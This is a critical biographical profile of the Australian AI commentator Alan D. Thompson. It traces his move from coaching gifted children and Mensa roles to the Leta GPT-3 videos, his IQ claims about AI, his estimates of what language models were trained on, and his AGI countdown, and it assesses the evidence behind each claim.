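# Alan D. Thompson: from gifted education and Mensa to LifeArchitect.ai

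## Who is Alan D. Thompson, and what did he do before AI?

Alan D. Thompson is an Australian consultant and writer on artificial intelligence (AI). He runs the website LifeArchitect.ai, writes a paid newsletter called The Memo, has a YouTube channel, and advises and speaks to companies and governments. He turned to AI around 2020. For most of the previous decade, he coached gifted children and their families, wrote books for parents and held roles in Mensa. Newspapers and Mensa's magazine recorded some of this earlier career. The rest comes from Thompson's biographical notes. Podcasts and speakers' bureaus reprint these in nearly the same words, so a claim repeated in several places may still have a single source.

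Mensa is a society for people who score in the top 2 percent on an accepted intelligence test. National bodies such as Australian Mensa belong to Mensa International, which has more than 150,000 members in over 100 countries. An IQ test ranks a person against others of the same age. Most modern tests set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so the top 10 percent score about 119 or higher and the top 2 percent about 131 or higher. Giftedness means ability well above what is usual for a child's age. People often measure it by IQ, but also in other ways, and there is no single cut-off. Thompson told The Canberra Times in 2018 that gifted children fall in the top 10 percent, "or for Mensa, in the top 2 per cent".

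An IQ score also means little without its scale. PerthNow's *Genius new normal for Zander* (2016), which quotes Thompson, describes a boy with an IQ of 150 as "brighter than 98 per cent" of people. On the usual scale, only about one person in 2,300 scores that high. A score of 150 matches the 98 per cent figure only on a wider scale, with a standard deviation of 24, which some tests use.

Thompson's later work also uses the terms "large language model" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). A large language model is an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict and produce language; ChatGPT runs on one. AGI has many competing definitions, and Thompson defines it as a machine that performs at the level of an average human, including in physical action.

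### Education

Thompson's account of his education appears in the same wording in a guest biography on the podcast host Podbean and in a speakers' bureau listing, ICMI's *Dr Alan D. Thompson Book as a speaker/entertainer for your next event*. He completed a Bachelor of Science in computer science, AI and psychology at Edith Cowan University in 2004. In 2017 he studied gifted education at Flinders University, but the biographies do not name a qualification. That year he also became a Fellow of the Institute of Coaching, which the biographies describe as affiliated with Harvard Medical School, though the fellowship is not a Harvard degree.

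His last qualification is a 2021 doctorate from "Emerson". Neither biography gives the institution's full name, its accreditation or the field of the degree, and there is no independent confirmation of any of the three. Thompson did nearly all of his work with gifted children before 2021, and newspapers in 2016 and 2017 called him Mr Thompson.

### Coaching gifted children

Thompson's business was called Life Architect, and the copyright notice on its website starts in 2011. He told The Canberra Times that he had worked with a lot of guitarists in an earlier career.

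On his web page *Coaching*, Thompson uses the International Coach Federation's definition of a coach as a partner in a "thought-provoking and creative process" that helps clients get more out of their abilities. In a primer for parents, *What do you do?*, he wrote that most of his young clients were in the top 10 percent for IQ, and often in the top 1 percent. He also cited a 2016 federation report for the claim that fewer than 1 percent of coaches specialise in families. In *Gifted Families*, he offered programs of three, six, nine or twelve months, with parent and child together at every session. He built the programs around a "blueprint" for identifying a child's strengths that he had found in Scottsdale, Arizona.

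The case stories on *Coaching* illustrate the sessions. "David", aged eight, had twelve sessions over three months, which used Lego models to ask and answer questions and included some handwriting work, with drawing as homework. "Lauren", nine, with an IQ of about 135 and a fear of failure, had three sessions in a month. "Nathan", fourteen, had changed schools after bullying and had already seen a counsellor. Over twelve sessions he made videos, kept a journal and wrote a script for his life over the next three months to five years. In the stories, each child gains confidence or focus, David's grades improve, and Nathan wins a place on a course at an American university.

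These stories are weak evidence that the coaching worked. Thompson notes that he changed some names and sometimes combined two or more clients into one story. There are no before-and-after measures and no comparison with similar children who had no coach. A boy who leaves a school where he was bullied may well recover his focus without coaching. The comparisons with famous people are even weaker. Nathan's IQ is supposedly in line with the "reported" IQ of Albert Einstein, but there is no record of Einstein taking an IQ test.

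According to *Tributes*, a page of testimonials that Thompson picked, he wrote reports on acceleration, which means moving a child ahead of their age group. An academic in Adelaide wrote to him that a school had responded to one report with grade-skipping plans and one-on-one teaching for a ten-year-old. Thompson also coached adults, including a woman in Sydney who credited nine sessions with getting her the job she wanted.

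In The Australian's *Different path to adulthood* (2017), Thompson said acceleration was nearly always appropriate and mentioned an eight-year-old client who was doing Year 11 subjects. He thought acceleration could happen in an ordinary school. A year later he told The Canberra Times that the traditional classroom was "completely inappropriate" for prodigies, though he was not sure that home schooling was a fantastic alternative. These positions are compatible, since prodigies are a tiny part of the gifted.

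Some of his other statements hold up less well. In Kidspot's *Is my child really gifted?* (2016), he said that Australia did not really have any schools that cater for gifted children, yet New South Wales has long run academically selective state high schools. PerthNow reported his view that technology and better teaching had made "borderline gifted" the new "average". Giftedness is a matter of rank, so the top tenth of an age group cannot become its average, although test scores did rise between generations for much of the twentieth century when measured against the same old norms.

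### The books

Thompson says he has written six books. He became known among parents for *Bright: Seeing superstars, listening to their worlds, and moving out of the way* (2016), which grew out of "Bright to brilliant", an essay he published in the Journal of Australian Mensa in 2014.

The essay opens with five children who went on to do remarkable things, including the physicist Stephen Wolfram and the Apple designer Jonathan Ive. Thompson then distinguishes "gifted" from "high-achiever", two terms that people often confuse. He uses "gifted" for an inner experience, following the Columbus Group, a circle of American specialists, who define it as uneven development of a child's mind, with advanced thinking and heightened intensity. A "high-achiever" turns that experience into results in the world. A child can be either one without the other, and Thompson argues that mainstream schooling,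 which he compares to a standard railway gauge, will never be enough to connect the two. He recommends tailored education that starts from the child's own strengths, needs and obsessions.

The distinction is useful, but the argument from examples is not, because Thompson chose all five children for how they turned out. They don't show how many equally bright children with equally supportive parents did nothing out of the ordinary. He also writes that giftedness and achievement go together in "every case of world-changers". That is hard to reconcile with his own coaching page, which puts the reported IQs of James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, and the physicist Richard Feynman in the 120s. Both would count as gifted under Thompson's top 10 percent threshold but miss Mensa's top 2 percent cutoff.

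*Bright* is a practical book. Katie Ravich, an artist whose son belonged to Australian Mensa, reviewed it in the Journal of Australian Mensa (2017). She singled out the "Take it further" section at the end of each chapter, which has questions for the parent, questions for the child, and things to read, watch or hear. Her favourite idea was that parents should learn to get out of the way. She was not a neutral reviewer, since she had found Thompson's website while looking for a coach for her son and had chosen him. An extract on *Coaching* describes Isabelle, a three-year-old who likes dinosaurs and finds that the other children at her English nursery cannot talk with her. She tries to escape, then misbehaves, and finally resorts to baby talk. Thompson calls this "playing down" and thinks it does serious harm, because a child who hides her ability for long enough loses her sense of who she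 is.

His biographies also mention that a copy of *Bright* would travel to the moon on the Peregrine lander. Peregrine launched in January 2024 but lost propellant soon afterwards and burned up in Earth's atmosphere without reaching the moon.

Thompson signed the introduction to *Connected* in Perth in January 2020, and says the book adapts his doctoral dissertation. It is about intuition in "smart people", from child prodigies to Nobel laureates. He defines intuition as an innate process by which people know something directly, without analytic reasoning, "bridging the gap between the conscious and universal minds". The book has parts on "sending and receiving", imaginary friends and synchronicity. It also includes an interview with Rupert Sheldrake, a biologist best known for defending telepathy and for a theory of "morphic resonance" that most scientists reject.

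Thompson attributes some striking cases to logic or practice rather than intuition. The first chapter opens with a ten-year-old girl who warned her family of the 2004 tsunami because she recognised the signs, which he attributes to logic. He credits thousands of hours of practice for the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo connecting with a ball in total darkness. He then describes a woman who feels that her distant son is in trouble, dials a string of digits that has come into her head, and reaches the emergency room that has just treated him. In the introduction, Thompson writes that neither odds nor anything else can explain some intuitive experiences. A single story cannot establish this. One would need to know how many worried parents had a hunch that led nowhere, and whether anyone wrote down the details at the time. Thompson acknowledged that his approach was far from ordinary research, telling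 the Our Gifted Kids Podcast (2021), "Let's call it the opposite of science." He added that one trigger for the book was how many of his seven- and eight-year-old clients had imaginary friends.

His other titles include *Best*, for adults, and *People like me*, for gifted toddlers. He also worked on *The Ultimate Coach*, about the coach Steve Hardison. Podbean lists him as the book's co-author, and the biography on the same page describes him as its catalyst and researcher.

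### Television and press

Journalists used Thompson as a source on clever children from at least 2014, when The West Australian's *Harnessing intelligence of gifted children* introduced him as an "adult Mensan and author". He later gave radio interviews on the ABC, 6PR and 2GB. His best-documented television work is *Making Child Prodigies*, a six-part 2018 ABC series about five children. The Canberra Times reported that he helped find two of them, the guitarist Callum McPhie and a young scientist called Finn, both Mensa members. His biographies also list consulting work for *Decoding Genius*, a series by General Electric, for *60 Minutes* and for *Child Genius*.

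The Canberra Times interview is the fullest independent record of Thompson's views on prodigies. He defined a prodigy as a child who works at the level of an expert adult. The newspaper's paraphrase adds a high IQ as a requirement, but Thompson is quoted as saying that a prodigy's IQ can be "anywhere" and that all prodigies have working memory in the top 0.01 percent, or one child in 10,000. He attributed prodigies' abilities half to genes and half to upbringing. The series estimated that Australia had fewer than 100 prodigies under twelve. Thompson pointed out that the American psychologist Joanne Ruthsatz thinks they are much rarer, perhaps one in a million or even one in ten million. At one in a million, Australia would have about four under twelve, so the two estimates almost certainly rely on different definitions.

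### What he did in Mensa

Thompson's work for Australian Mensa is well documented. Kidspot called him "Australian Mensa's National Gifted Children's Coordinator" in 2016. In the society's magazine, Ravich recalled a seminar he gave as "our Mensa Gifted Children's Coordinator" at the national gifted conference in Sydney. The magazine is the stronger evidence because its editors would have known who held a Mensa post, while titles in the press can come from the person interviewed.

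Thompson's international role in Mensa is less well documented. The Canberra Times described him in 2018 as chairman of Mensa International's Gifted Youth Committee, which Mensa International describes as an appointed team from across the world that supports gifted young people in education, policy and advocacy. Thompson's biographies call it the "gifted families committee", presumably the same body, and add that he served two consecutive terms as chairman and shared best practice among 54 countries. The details about his terms and the 54 countries come only from his own account, not from Mensa. He left Mensa in 2020.

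Thompson chaired an appointed Mensa International committee on gifted families. The ICMI listing shortens this to "former Chairman, Mensa International (gifted families)", and a reader who skips the brackets will take him for the head of the whole society. That office is the International Chairman. According to Mensa International's *Officers*, a board of directors governs the organisation, and an executive committee handles daily business. The International Chairman sits on that committee with three directors, the treasurer and the chairs of the largest national groups. Thompson's website also pairs him with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who was a vice-president of Mensa International, a title that, unlike Thompson's, belonged to the society as a whole.

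### "Human intelligence research"

The Podbean and ICMI biographies both call Thompson a "major contributor to human intelligence research and practice". The description of his practice is accurate enough, and the main evidence for the research is a survey he ran with a co-author for Australian Mensa. The survey, reported in *Gifted Children's Summary Report* (Thompson and King, 2015), was open to all members from 31 August to 30 September 2015 and received 111 responses, around 25 percent of the active child members at the time.

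That implies about 440 active child members in the whole country. Two years later, Thompson told The Australian that Australia had 400,000 gifted students between the ages of four and seventeen, so Mensa's children were roughly one in 900 of that group. They were also unusual because their families had sought out a test and then chosen to join a club. About three quarters of them did not reply to the survey, which made the sample more selective still. Even a random sample of 111 would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way on a figure near 50 percent, and that margin does not account for bias from self-selection. Thompson and King warned readers not to regard the results as representative of gifted children in Australia or of their families' experiences. A society like Mensa can use such a survey to learn what some of its own families report and want, and perhaps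 to find questions for a better study.

Beyond the survey, Thompson produced little that a psychologist would call research. *Articles*, his index of his work on giftedness, lists essays, interviews, a seminar chart and the Mensa report, but no peer-reviewed paper by him. The academic work on the page is by others, including Miraca Gross, an Australian professor who studied highly gifted children. Thompson wrote in *What do you do?* that he had compiled much of the peer-reviewed literature on coaching children and had added to the research base "where possible", but he did not name the additions. According to his biographies, a Department of Education policy on high-potential students also referenced his work, but the biographies do not identify the passage.

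Ravich's review probably describes what he was good at more fairly. She had been reading about gifted children for eleven years and already knew most of the information in his videos, but she valued him for picking out the best of it and putting it in clear language.

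## How did he move from gifted children to AI?

Thompson traces his interest in AI to 1991, when he wrote a chatbot in QBasic, a programming language for beginners. His 2004 degree also included AI, so he describes his later move as "rejoining" the field, although he lists no work on AI between the degree and 2018.

The first sign of a change is a keynote called "Integrated AI", which Thompson (2025), in *Technical highlights*, lists for the 2018 Asia Pacific Conference on Giftedness. By "integrated" he means AI that connects to the human mind, eventually through a device in the brain. The World Council for Gifted and Talented Children's *15th Asia Pacific Conference on Giftedness* gives the place and dates as Bangkok, 20 to 24 August, but the evidence for the talk itself is Thompson's own list. In 2019 he also ran a workshop for a school in Central Asia on the "big questions" of Elon Musk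 and Joshua Dahn, who ran Ad Astra, a small private school for gifted children at Musk's rocket company, SpaceX.

### The 2020 article

In May 2020 the Journal of Australian Mensa published Thompson's *The new irrelevance of intelligence*. A magazine had asked him what we still do not know about intelligence but would like to. He replied that he did not think intelligence would be "a driving factor in a few years from now".

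His argument started with the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote in 2005 that we could in principle work out how the brain operates and reproduce its abilities in more powerful computers. Thompson then turned to "neural lace", a term from Iain M. Banks's novels for an implant that links a brain to a computer. Musk's company Neuralink had shown an early version in 2019. Thompson compared such implants to clothing, language and the iPhone, none of which he considered a necessity, and he was certain that people would accept them at least as fast as they had accepted the iPhone. Once everyone had one, he argued, a person's own memory and processing speed would stop mattering because the machine would supply both, and the average IQ "might be closer to 1,000". Exams, essays and whole careers would become pointless, and so would the long campaign for better schooling for gifted children,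 which had been much of Thompson's own work. He hoped that people would then turn to imagination, motivation and kindness.

The weakest step is the one about implants. Thompson was certain of rapid acceptance only "to the extent that this is painless and non-invasive", but he defines neural lace as an implant. He describes the threads as sewn into the scalp, whereas Neuralink's threads go through the skull into the brain. The company first implanted its device in a person in January 2024 to let a paralysed man control a computer, a much narrower aim than giving healthy people "the sum of all knowledge".

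Thompson takes the figure of 1,000 from the physicist Stephen Hsu, but the "brain upgrades" they discussed were changes to babies' genes and had nothing to do with computers. The average IQ is also 100 by definition, however clever people become. Measured against people today, a score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the mean, which no test could measure.

Even if everyone got an implant, differences between people might remain, just as two people with the same phone and search engine can do very different things with them. Thompson's argument requires the machine to do so much of the thinking that the human contribution no longer makes a noticeable difference, which he assumes more than he argues for. He also expects that seeing twenty steps ahead will make everyone ethical, like "cooperative and benevolent chess grandmasters", but foresight can also serve competition, as it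 does in actual chess.

### Leaving Mensa

The article does not mention GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI announced at the end of that month. This matters because Thompson gives two accounts of why he left Mensa in 2020. In one, he left after the article, which he calls polarizing. In the other, given in *AI + IQ testing (human vs AI)* (Thompson, 2021), he says he gave up his committee chairmanship after seeing GPT-3 outperform his prodigy clients. Both accounts can be true, but he had declared human intelligence irrelevant before he could have tried the model, so GPT-3 probably strengthened a view he already held.

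It is hard to tell how polarizing the article was, because Thompson quotes no member who objected and there seems to be no published reply from Mensa or its members. Some readers may well have disliked being told, in their own society's journal, that a high IQ would soon be ordinary. It is also unclear what he saw GPT-3 do in 2020, since his first published conversation with it dates from April 2021.

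### Leta AI

GPT-3 produced text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia. It could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or about 1,430 words by Thompson's estimate, so it lost the start of a long conversation. The original GPT-3 continued whatever text it received and was not built as a chatbot, so a user who wanted a conversation had to write an opening, called a prompt, that was likely to continue as one.

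Thompson held his first conversation with "Leta" on 8 April 2021. He chose the name in honour of Leta Hollingworth, an American psychologist who studied children with very high IQs. As he explains in *The GPT-3 Leta video series*, he made each video in stages:

- He typed his questions and received the answers as text.
- He pasted the answers into Synthesia, a service that generates video of a lifelike presenter speaking any text. Thirty seconds of speech took about five minutes to process.
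- He filmed himself asking the questions again and reacting to the clips.

Thompson was open about this method. He also said he re-asked perhaps one question in ten, so there was "a bit of 'cherry picking'". From about episode 37, he showed a recording of the text conversation at the end. He calls his reactions on camera genuine and says he was hearing the responses for the first time, though he had already held the conversation in writing.

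The character of Leta came partly from the prompts. Episodes 0 to 36 used Emerson, a chatbot that the company Quickchat had built on GPT-3 (unrelated to the "Emerson" of Thompson's doctorate). For later episodes, Thompson wrote his own prompt, which *Leta AI Series Archive* (Thompson, 2021) reproduces in full. It describes Leta as "helpful, cheeky, clever, and articulate" and tells the model to draw on the wisdom of the Dalai Lama and three self-help figures. It also describes a conversation with "a human named Alan", and when the comedian and musician Reggie Watts asked the questions in February 2023, the model kept calling him Alan.

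Thompson counts 67 episodes, though the numbering in *Leta transcripts* runs from 0 to 67. The last episode, on 8 April 2023, used the newer GPT-4. He reported over one million views in April 2022, in *Integrated AI / Index*, and later more than five million. When OpenAI withdrew the original GPT-3 from its public testing page in July 2023, he wrote that Leta had "passed away" and invited condolences. But he also told readers to think of Leta and GPT-3 only as very good text predictors, and said he was not sure whether Leta was conscious.

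### The "rising tide" paper and the conference talk

Two months into the series, *Integrated AI: The rising tide lifting all boats* (Thompson, 2021) brought GPT-3 into the Mensa article's argument. Thompson had asked the chatbot to name five things it was good at and five words that described it. His cleverest young clients usually needed several minutes to answer these questions, but he wrote that the chatbot took seconds, "as if it knows itself completely".

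One of the five things was playing football. The five words included "intelligent", "smart" and "helpful". Thompson called the exchange "unprompted", but Emerson had a hidden prompt. Thompson later shared an alleged leak of it, in which Quickchat told the chatbot that it was "very intelligent". If the leak was real, Emerson was repeating its instructions when it used the word "intelligent".

Thompson tested for creativity by searching Google for the exact words of a reply. If nothing came up, he labelled the reply "completely new". This test is easy to pass, since most sentences of ten words or more have never appeared before. One of his examples is a haiku that calls procrastination a thief stealing time and opportunities. The wording may be new, but the eighteenth-century poet Edward Young wrote "Procrastination is the thief of time". Thompson also praised a limerick as formally correct,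 although it does not rhyme. Still, a program that could produce a passable haiku on request was remarkable in early 2021, and few people outside the field had seen one.

The paper's main claim is that AI will let every human perform at a level that only prodigies and geniuses had reached. The title does not quite fit this claim, because if AI improved everyone's performance by the same amount, the gaps between people would remain. To level people out, AI would have to help those at the bottom more, and Thompson does not show that it would. He did warn readers to treat the paper as out of date within 24 months.

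He made the same argument at the World Gifted Conference, which the World Council for Gifted and Talented Children held online on two weekends from 31 July 2021. His talk reused the title of the Mensa article and featured the conversation of 8 April. The council's *Developing the Future of Gifted Education* (2021) does not include the talk among the live concurrent sessions, but the council listed on-demand sessions separately, and a recorded video would have belonged there.

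The recording, which Thompson published as episode 0, shows why Leta impressed him and how leniently he judged its answers. Leta divided 20 trillion by 5 trillion correctly and gave a good definition of the Flynn effect, the rise in test scores over the twentieth century. It also wrongly named Valentina Tereshkova, the first woman in space, as the first woman on the moon, where no woman had been. Thompson replied, "Those facts are great". He corrected a wrong answer about the council's director, but said "Excellent" when Leta claimed that AI was more than twice as smart as humans "according to the Turing test", which does not measure how smart one is relative to the other.

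### An IQ of 150

The publicity contained stronger claims than the paper. In the media release *AI fire alarm*, dated 20 July 2021, Thompson estimated Leta's full-scale IQ at "around 150" and said that AI was "far more intelligent than any person in the world already". These statements conflict, because more than three million people alive would score 150 or higher, and Thompson himself had credited the mathematician Terence Tao with an IQ above 200 in the Mensa article.

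The figure of 150 first appears in episode 4 of the *Leta transcripts*, from 12 May 2021. Before trying some questions from the 1905 test by the French psychologist Alfred Binet, Thompson asked Leta to estimate its own IQ, and it answered "Around 150". The test results were mixed. Leta correctly identified a fly, an ant, a butterfly and a flea as insects, but could not say what time it would be if a clock's hands swapped places. At the end Thompson said he did not want to guess its IQ, because it had no known age and this was not a formal test. Ten weeks later the release gave 150 as his own estimate. He has not said that he took the figure from the chatbot.

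He later gave a different reason in *The GPT-3 Leta video series*, which was that GPT-3 would easily beat some people in the top 0.1 percent on relevant subtests. This does not support the figure, because a pocket calculator also beats nearly everyone in that group at arithmetic, and people don't assign it an IQ. He also returned to the clock question and admitted that he had phrased it badly. Leta had replied that the hands would run in reverse, which he called an "excellent answer". He was right about the phrasing, since Binet's version gives the person a definite time to start from.

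Thompson wrote in *GPT-3.5 IQ testing using Raven's Progressive Matrices* that a registered psychologist must give a formal assessment one-on-one, usually over several hours. Even a careful tester would have had trouble with GPT-3, because the standard tests include tasks that need eyes, ears and hands, and there is no age group to compare a model with. The questions, or discussions of them, may also have been in a model's training data. CryptoSlate reported a possible case of this in *OpenAI's o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored 95 on a public Mensa test and 64 on one kept offline.

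A deeper problem is that an IQ test samples a few abilities and relies on those abilities tending to go together in people. Someone with an excellent vocabulary, for example, can usually also work out whether a staircase is dangerous. The economist Gary Smith asked GPT-3 four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) quotes the results, in which two answers were yes, one was no, and one was a question about whether he had a TV. An average over such uneven abilities predicts little about what the model will do next.

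In September 2021 Thompson repeated the claim with some test data. His release *AI is outperforming humans in both IQ and creativity in 2021* reported that AI scored "up to 40% higher" than the average human on trivia. GPT-3 scored 73 percent and people scored 52 percent, a gap of 21 percentage points. A rival model, Jurassic-1, scored 55.4 percent. These results are real, but trivia is where a model trained on a vast amount of text should do best, and the scores do not show that it was "smarter than genius-level adults", as the release also claimed.

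Later models did much better on tests of this kind. For Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, the clinical psychologist Eka Roivainen gave ChatGPT questions from a standard Wechsler test, and it scored a verbal IQ of 155. By September 2024, OpenAI's o1 was beating specialists with doctorates on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Thompson was early to expect language models to overtake people on written tests, though the evidence for his 2021 claims about GPT-3 was poor.

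Thompson now calls the Binet session "a fun experiment only" and lists five reasons why IQ is a poor fit for AI, including that the tests measure only part of intelligence and that scores become unreliable above about 155. On the same page, he still puts the IQ of the leading models of 2025 at 195 or more.

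## What does he publish at LifeArchitect.ai, and what does he say about AI?

Thompson's website changed from coaching to AI during 2021. The Leta videos began that April, the "rising tide" paper followed in June, and his first report on the data behind language models came in September. Some older material stayed online, including an article on why he would never buy a house.

The site's best-known reference work is the Models Table, which lists large language models with their sizes, training data and other details. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026) puts the number of models at more than 500. Developers announce these details in hundreds of separate papers and blog posts, so it helps to have them in one place. But the biggest companies no longer publish the size of their leading models, so Thompson has to estimate it. On his page *GPT-5*, for example, he estimates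 that the model has between 300 billion and 3 trillion parameters.

### What's in my AI?

In *What's in my AI?*, Thompson (2022) tried to work out what text seven language models, from OpenAI's GPT-1 to DeepMind's Gopher, were trained on. He sorted the text into Wikipedia, books, journals, pages linked from Reddit, Common Crawl (a huge archive of web pages) and everything else. He put figures that the developers had disclosed in bold, and figures that he had "determined" from other sources and assumptions in italics.

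For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-3 learned from two collections of books from the internet, Books1 with 12 billion tokens and Books2 with 55 billion. It didn't say which books they contained or how many gigabytes they took up, so Thompson looked for known collections of about the right size. For Books1 he suggested Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly out-of-copyright books. A research version of it took up 21 gigabytes, and he estimated that this was 12 billion tokens. For Books2 he suggested Bibliotik, a file-sharing site for ebooks. The research group EleutherAI had included 101 gigabytes from it in The Pile, a public training dataset.

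The arithmetic gives only weak support for matching Books1 with Gutenberg and Books2 with Bibliotik. The Gutenberg collection has a little over 3 billion words. At the 1.3 tokens per word that Thompson uses elsewhere on the same page, that is about 4 billion tokens, a third of Books1's 12 billion. Bibliotik's 101 gigabytes come to only 25 billion tokens at The Pile's own ratio of tokens to bytes, less than half of Books2. Thompson gets close to 55 billion by assuming one token for every 1.75 bytes, a ratio he found by dividing 21 gigabytes by Books1's 12 billion tokens. That ratio is right only if Books1 was Gutenberg. In The Pile's Gutenberg books, a token takes up about 3.7 bytes.

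Thompson also considered Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library, but ruled it out because its collections run to many terabytes. OpenAI could have used only part of it, however, and it now looks likely that it did. Authors suing OpenAI contend that its employees made both datasets from LibGen, according to Piracy Monitor's *OpenAI must produce internal communications that could be infringement smoking gun*. *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that a federal judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over its lawyers' messages about deleting LibGen data. *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) identifies the deleted data as Books1 and Books2. Thompson's guesses about the sources were therefore probably wrong. The figures in bold are unaffected because they came from OpenAI.

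### The GPT-5 and Grok papers

In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Datasets Likely Used to Train GPT-5*, Thompson (2024) applied the same approach to GPT-5 a year before OpenAI released it. He worked from the company's known partnerships, including deals with news publishers, and listed more than 27 datasets. He estimated that they held about 500 trillion tokens before filtering and more than 70 trillion after. His page on GPT-5 now gives about 114 trillion.

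A partnership shows at most that OpenAI could have used a dataset. The paper also covers Books1 and Books2. OpenAI's lawyers wrote in March 2024 that the company had stopped training on both in late 2021 and deleted them in mid-2022, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI's proposed reply reveals more on Books 1 2 datasets* (2025). If so, OpenAI could not have used either to train GPT-5 unless it had collected the books again.

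*What's in Grok?* (Thompson, 2025), his paper on the Grok models made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, relies even more on inference. Thompson released it through The Memo on 22 January 2025 and revised it in February. Under the main table he notes, "Dataset choices are estimated, numbers are disclosed." He took collections whose sizes other organisations had published and assumed that xAI had used something similar. One of his reasons was that former DeepMind employees at xAI could rebuild a dataset they knew from their old job. He weighted the collections partly by his own "subjective" score for quality.

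This is a reasonable way to sketch how someone might build such a model, but it can't show what xAI did. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, gives the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. The 2022 paper was free, so anyone could follow its workings and find the mistakes. The full GPT-5 and Grok papers are available only to paying subscribers to The Memo, which makes them harder to check even though they involve more guesswork.

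### The Memo and the YouTube channel

Thompson emails The Memo to subscribers through Substack, a newsletter platform. A directory entry from late May 2026, Reletter's *The Memo by LifeArchitect.ai*, lists 169 issues since the newsletter's founding four years earlier, around 2022. That is roughly three issues a month, while Thompson promises about one on his subscription page, *The Memo*. Some editions are free and others are for paying subscribers, and people in lower-income countries can ask for a reduced price.

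The edition of 16 January 2026 is typical. It is laid out like an office memo, with the current AGI and ASI figures at the top. Below them are short news summaries with links, a policy section, new tools to try, and an invitation to an online roundtable for subscribers. Thompson adds his own comments throughout. In this edition he gave a mock award for resisting change to the mathematician Joel David Hamkins, who had said he did not find AI helpful in his work. Thompson replied that AI systems kept solving open problems. AI went on to resolve several famous conjectures later in 2026, which supported his point.

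His figures for the readership are less convincing. On the subscription page, Thompson claims more than 10,000 readers in 152 countries and "thousands of paid subscribers". In the January edition, he claims "10,000+ full subscribers", meaning those with access to everything. Reletter, however, lists "Hundreds of paid subscribers". Substack uses the same wording for the lowest level of its bestseller badge, which starts at 100 paid subscribers, and has higher levels for thousands and tens of thousands. The Memo can therefore be a Substack bestseller, as Thompson says, with only a few hundred paid subscribers.

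If Reletter copied the badge correctly, Substack counted fewer than 1,000 paid subscribers in May 2026. Thompson may also count group subscriptions or customers who pay him another way, but he gives no breakdown. A total of 10,000 readers is plausible if most read for free.

Thompson's YouTube channel is best known for Leta. He has also made videos about new models, such as DeepMind's Gato and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy. According to his biography page, *AI Consultant*, he live-streamed the release of ChatGPT.

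### The AGI countdown

Thompson's "conservative countdown" is a single percentage for how near he judges AGI to be. He keeps a log of AI news and decides, item by item, whether to raise the figure. He has no formula for this. Some of the main steps were:

| Date | Figure | What Thompson credited |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 30% | GPT-3 |
| March 2023 | 48% | GPT-4 |
| December 2024 | 88% | OpenAI's o3 |
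| March 2025 | 92% | Gemini Robotics, a Google DeepMind model that controls robots |
| January 2026 | 97% | A plan to put Google DeepMind's models into Boston Dynamics robots |
| September 2026 | 99% | Helix 2.5, a model for Figure's humanoid robots |

The figure was still 99 percent in November 2026. He has often been more cautious than the people he quotes. In October 2023, when Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that AGI was "already here", Thompson's figure was 55 to 56 percent.

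As a rough guide, Thompson uses around 50 percent to mean truthful answers, around 60 percent to mean a language model in a robot body, and around 80 percent to mean passing a test by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The countdown reached 50 percent in June 2023 and passed 80 percent in September 2024. But in a table of human abilities on the same page, Thompson does not tick truthfulness or coffee-making until 2026.

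Thompson is generous with some of the steps. The January 2026 rise was for a partnership that had just begun. In September, Helix 2.5 tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never seen. This was impressive, and Thompson wrote that it had fulfilled the Wozniak test "at scale". But none of those tasks involves making coffee, and the success rate was 56 percent, while an average person can make a bed nearly every time.

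According to his notes, the last 1 percent depends on a robot assembling something like IKEA furniture, with its many small steps and fasteners. In November 2026 he wrote that this was still open, but the table has a tick for it under 2026. The table also has ticks for sensing temperature and texture by touch, though he called both open in a note from the same month. Taste has no tick. So either the table overstates progress or more than one ability is missing.

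It is also unclear what 100 percent would mean. Thompson usually compares AI with the average human, but further down the page he gives a "short version" in which AGI is as good as or better than a human "in every aspect", which is a far higher standard. He also accepts abilities from different systems, so one robot could make the bed while another builds the bookcase, though an average person does both. The countdown could therefore reach 100 percent before any single machine meets his definition.

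#### Does AGI need a body?

Most definitions of AGI concern only mental work, but Thompson's is stricter. One of his readers objected to it by pointing to Stephen Hawking, who lost the use of his body without becoming less intelligent. The reader argued that putting a language model into a robot would make the model more useful but no smarter.

Thompson answered that intelligence includes dealing with new situations, some of which are physical. He added that Hawking moved normally for more than two decades before his illness and may have needed that experience to do physics, and that the major IQ tests for children include tasks with blocks and other objects.

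The second answer is the most interesting, but it supports a different claim, that a mind may need a body to learn about the world. Even then, a model might learn some of the same things from video or simulation. The answer does not show that Hawking at 60 lacked general intelligence, and a definition of AGI has to account for his case. IQ tests use blocks mainly to test reasoning about shapes. Thompson's requirement makes more sense as a practical one. If the question is when machines can do what ordinary people do, then cooking, cleaning and repairs count.

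His main published dispute about the definition of AGI is with Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed their own in October 2025. They measure AGI against a well-educated adult, leave out physical abilities, and score GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 58 percent. Thompson's countdown stood at 95 percent that month. He accused them of moving the goalposts from average to expert performance and of ignoring physical abilities. He also objected to their use of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, which divides intelligence into broad abilities, because he considers it highly controversial.

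He has a point about the goalposts, because a well-educated adult is a higher standard than an average one, though still far from an expert in every field. His objection to the model is odd, because the current Stanford-Binet test, which he cites in his argument about bodies, is based on it. He also called the paper biased because a long-time critic of AI co-wrote it, but that has no bearing on whether the definition is good. Most of the gap between the two scores probably comes from the different definitions and ways of awarding points, so neither score refutes the other.

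### The ASI checklist

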